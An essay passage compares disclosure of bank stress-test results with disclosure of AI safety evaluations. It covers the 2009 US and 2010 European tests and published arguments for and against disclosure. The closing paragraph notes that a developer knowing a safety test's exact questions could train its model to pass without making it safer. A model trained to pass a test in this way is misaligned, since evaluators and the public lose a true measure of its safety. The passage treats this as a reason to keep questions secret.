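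The public could see the bank's accounts but not the supervisors' confidential findings. The supervisors had both but acted too slowly. Publishing the findings in 2022 might have forced the bank and its supervisors to act in time, or it might only have started the run earlier.

### The argument over stress tests

The same dilemma arises with stress tests, in which a regulator estimates how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. They are the closest thing in banking to a safety evaluation of an AI model. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, American regulators published results for the 19 largest banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. The government had promised to supply the capital if investors would not. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino found in *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014) that investors had already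 worked out which banks were short of capital, but not how large the shortfalls were.

European regulators published their own stress test results in July 2010. Only seven of 91 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, and four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The American results were more credible partly because the test was tougher, but also because a response was already in place for every bank that fell short. Each had to raise a stated amount and had a source for the money.

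In *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* (2014), Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra conclude that disclosure is beneficial overall because it promotes financial stability, but they identify four drawbacks. Banks that lend to one another during temporary shortages may stop lending to any that look weak. Managers may choose investments that do well in the test instead of better ones. Depositors may overreact to bad news because each expects the others to panic. Traders may do less research of their own, which leaves supervisors with less to learn from market prices.

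The danger of panic is a weaker argument for secrecy in AI than in banking. A run can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived, and the damage spreads to other banks. If customers leave an AI developer because its chief executive can ignore failed safety tests, the public loses much less, although a developer short of money might cut its spending on safety.

Gaming the test is at least as serious a problem for AI as for banks. A developer that knows the exact questions in a safety test can train its model to pass without making it safer. That is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but disclosing who has to act if the model fails would not help anyone cheat.
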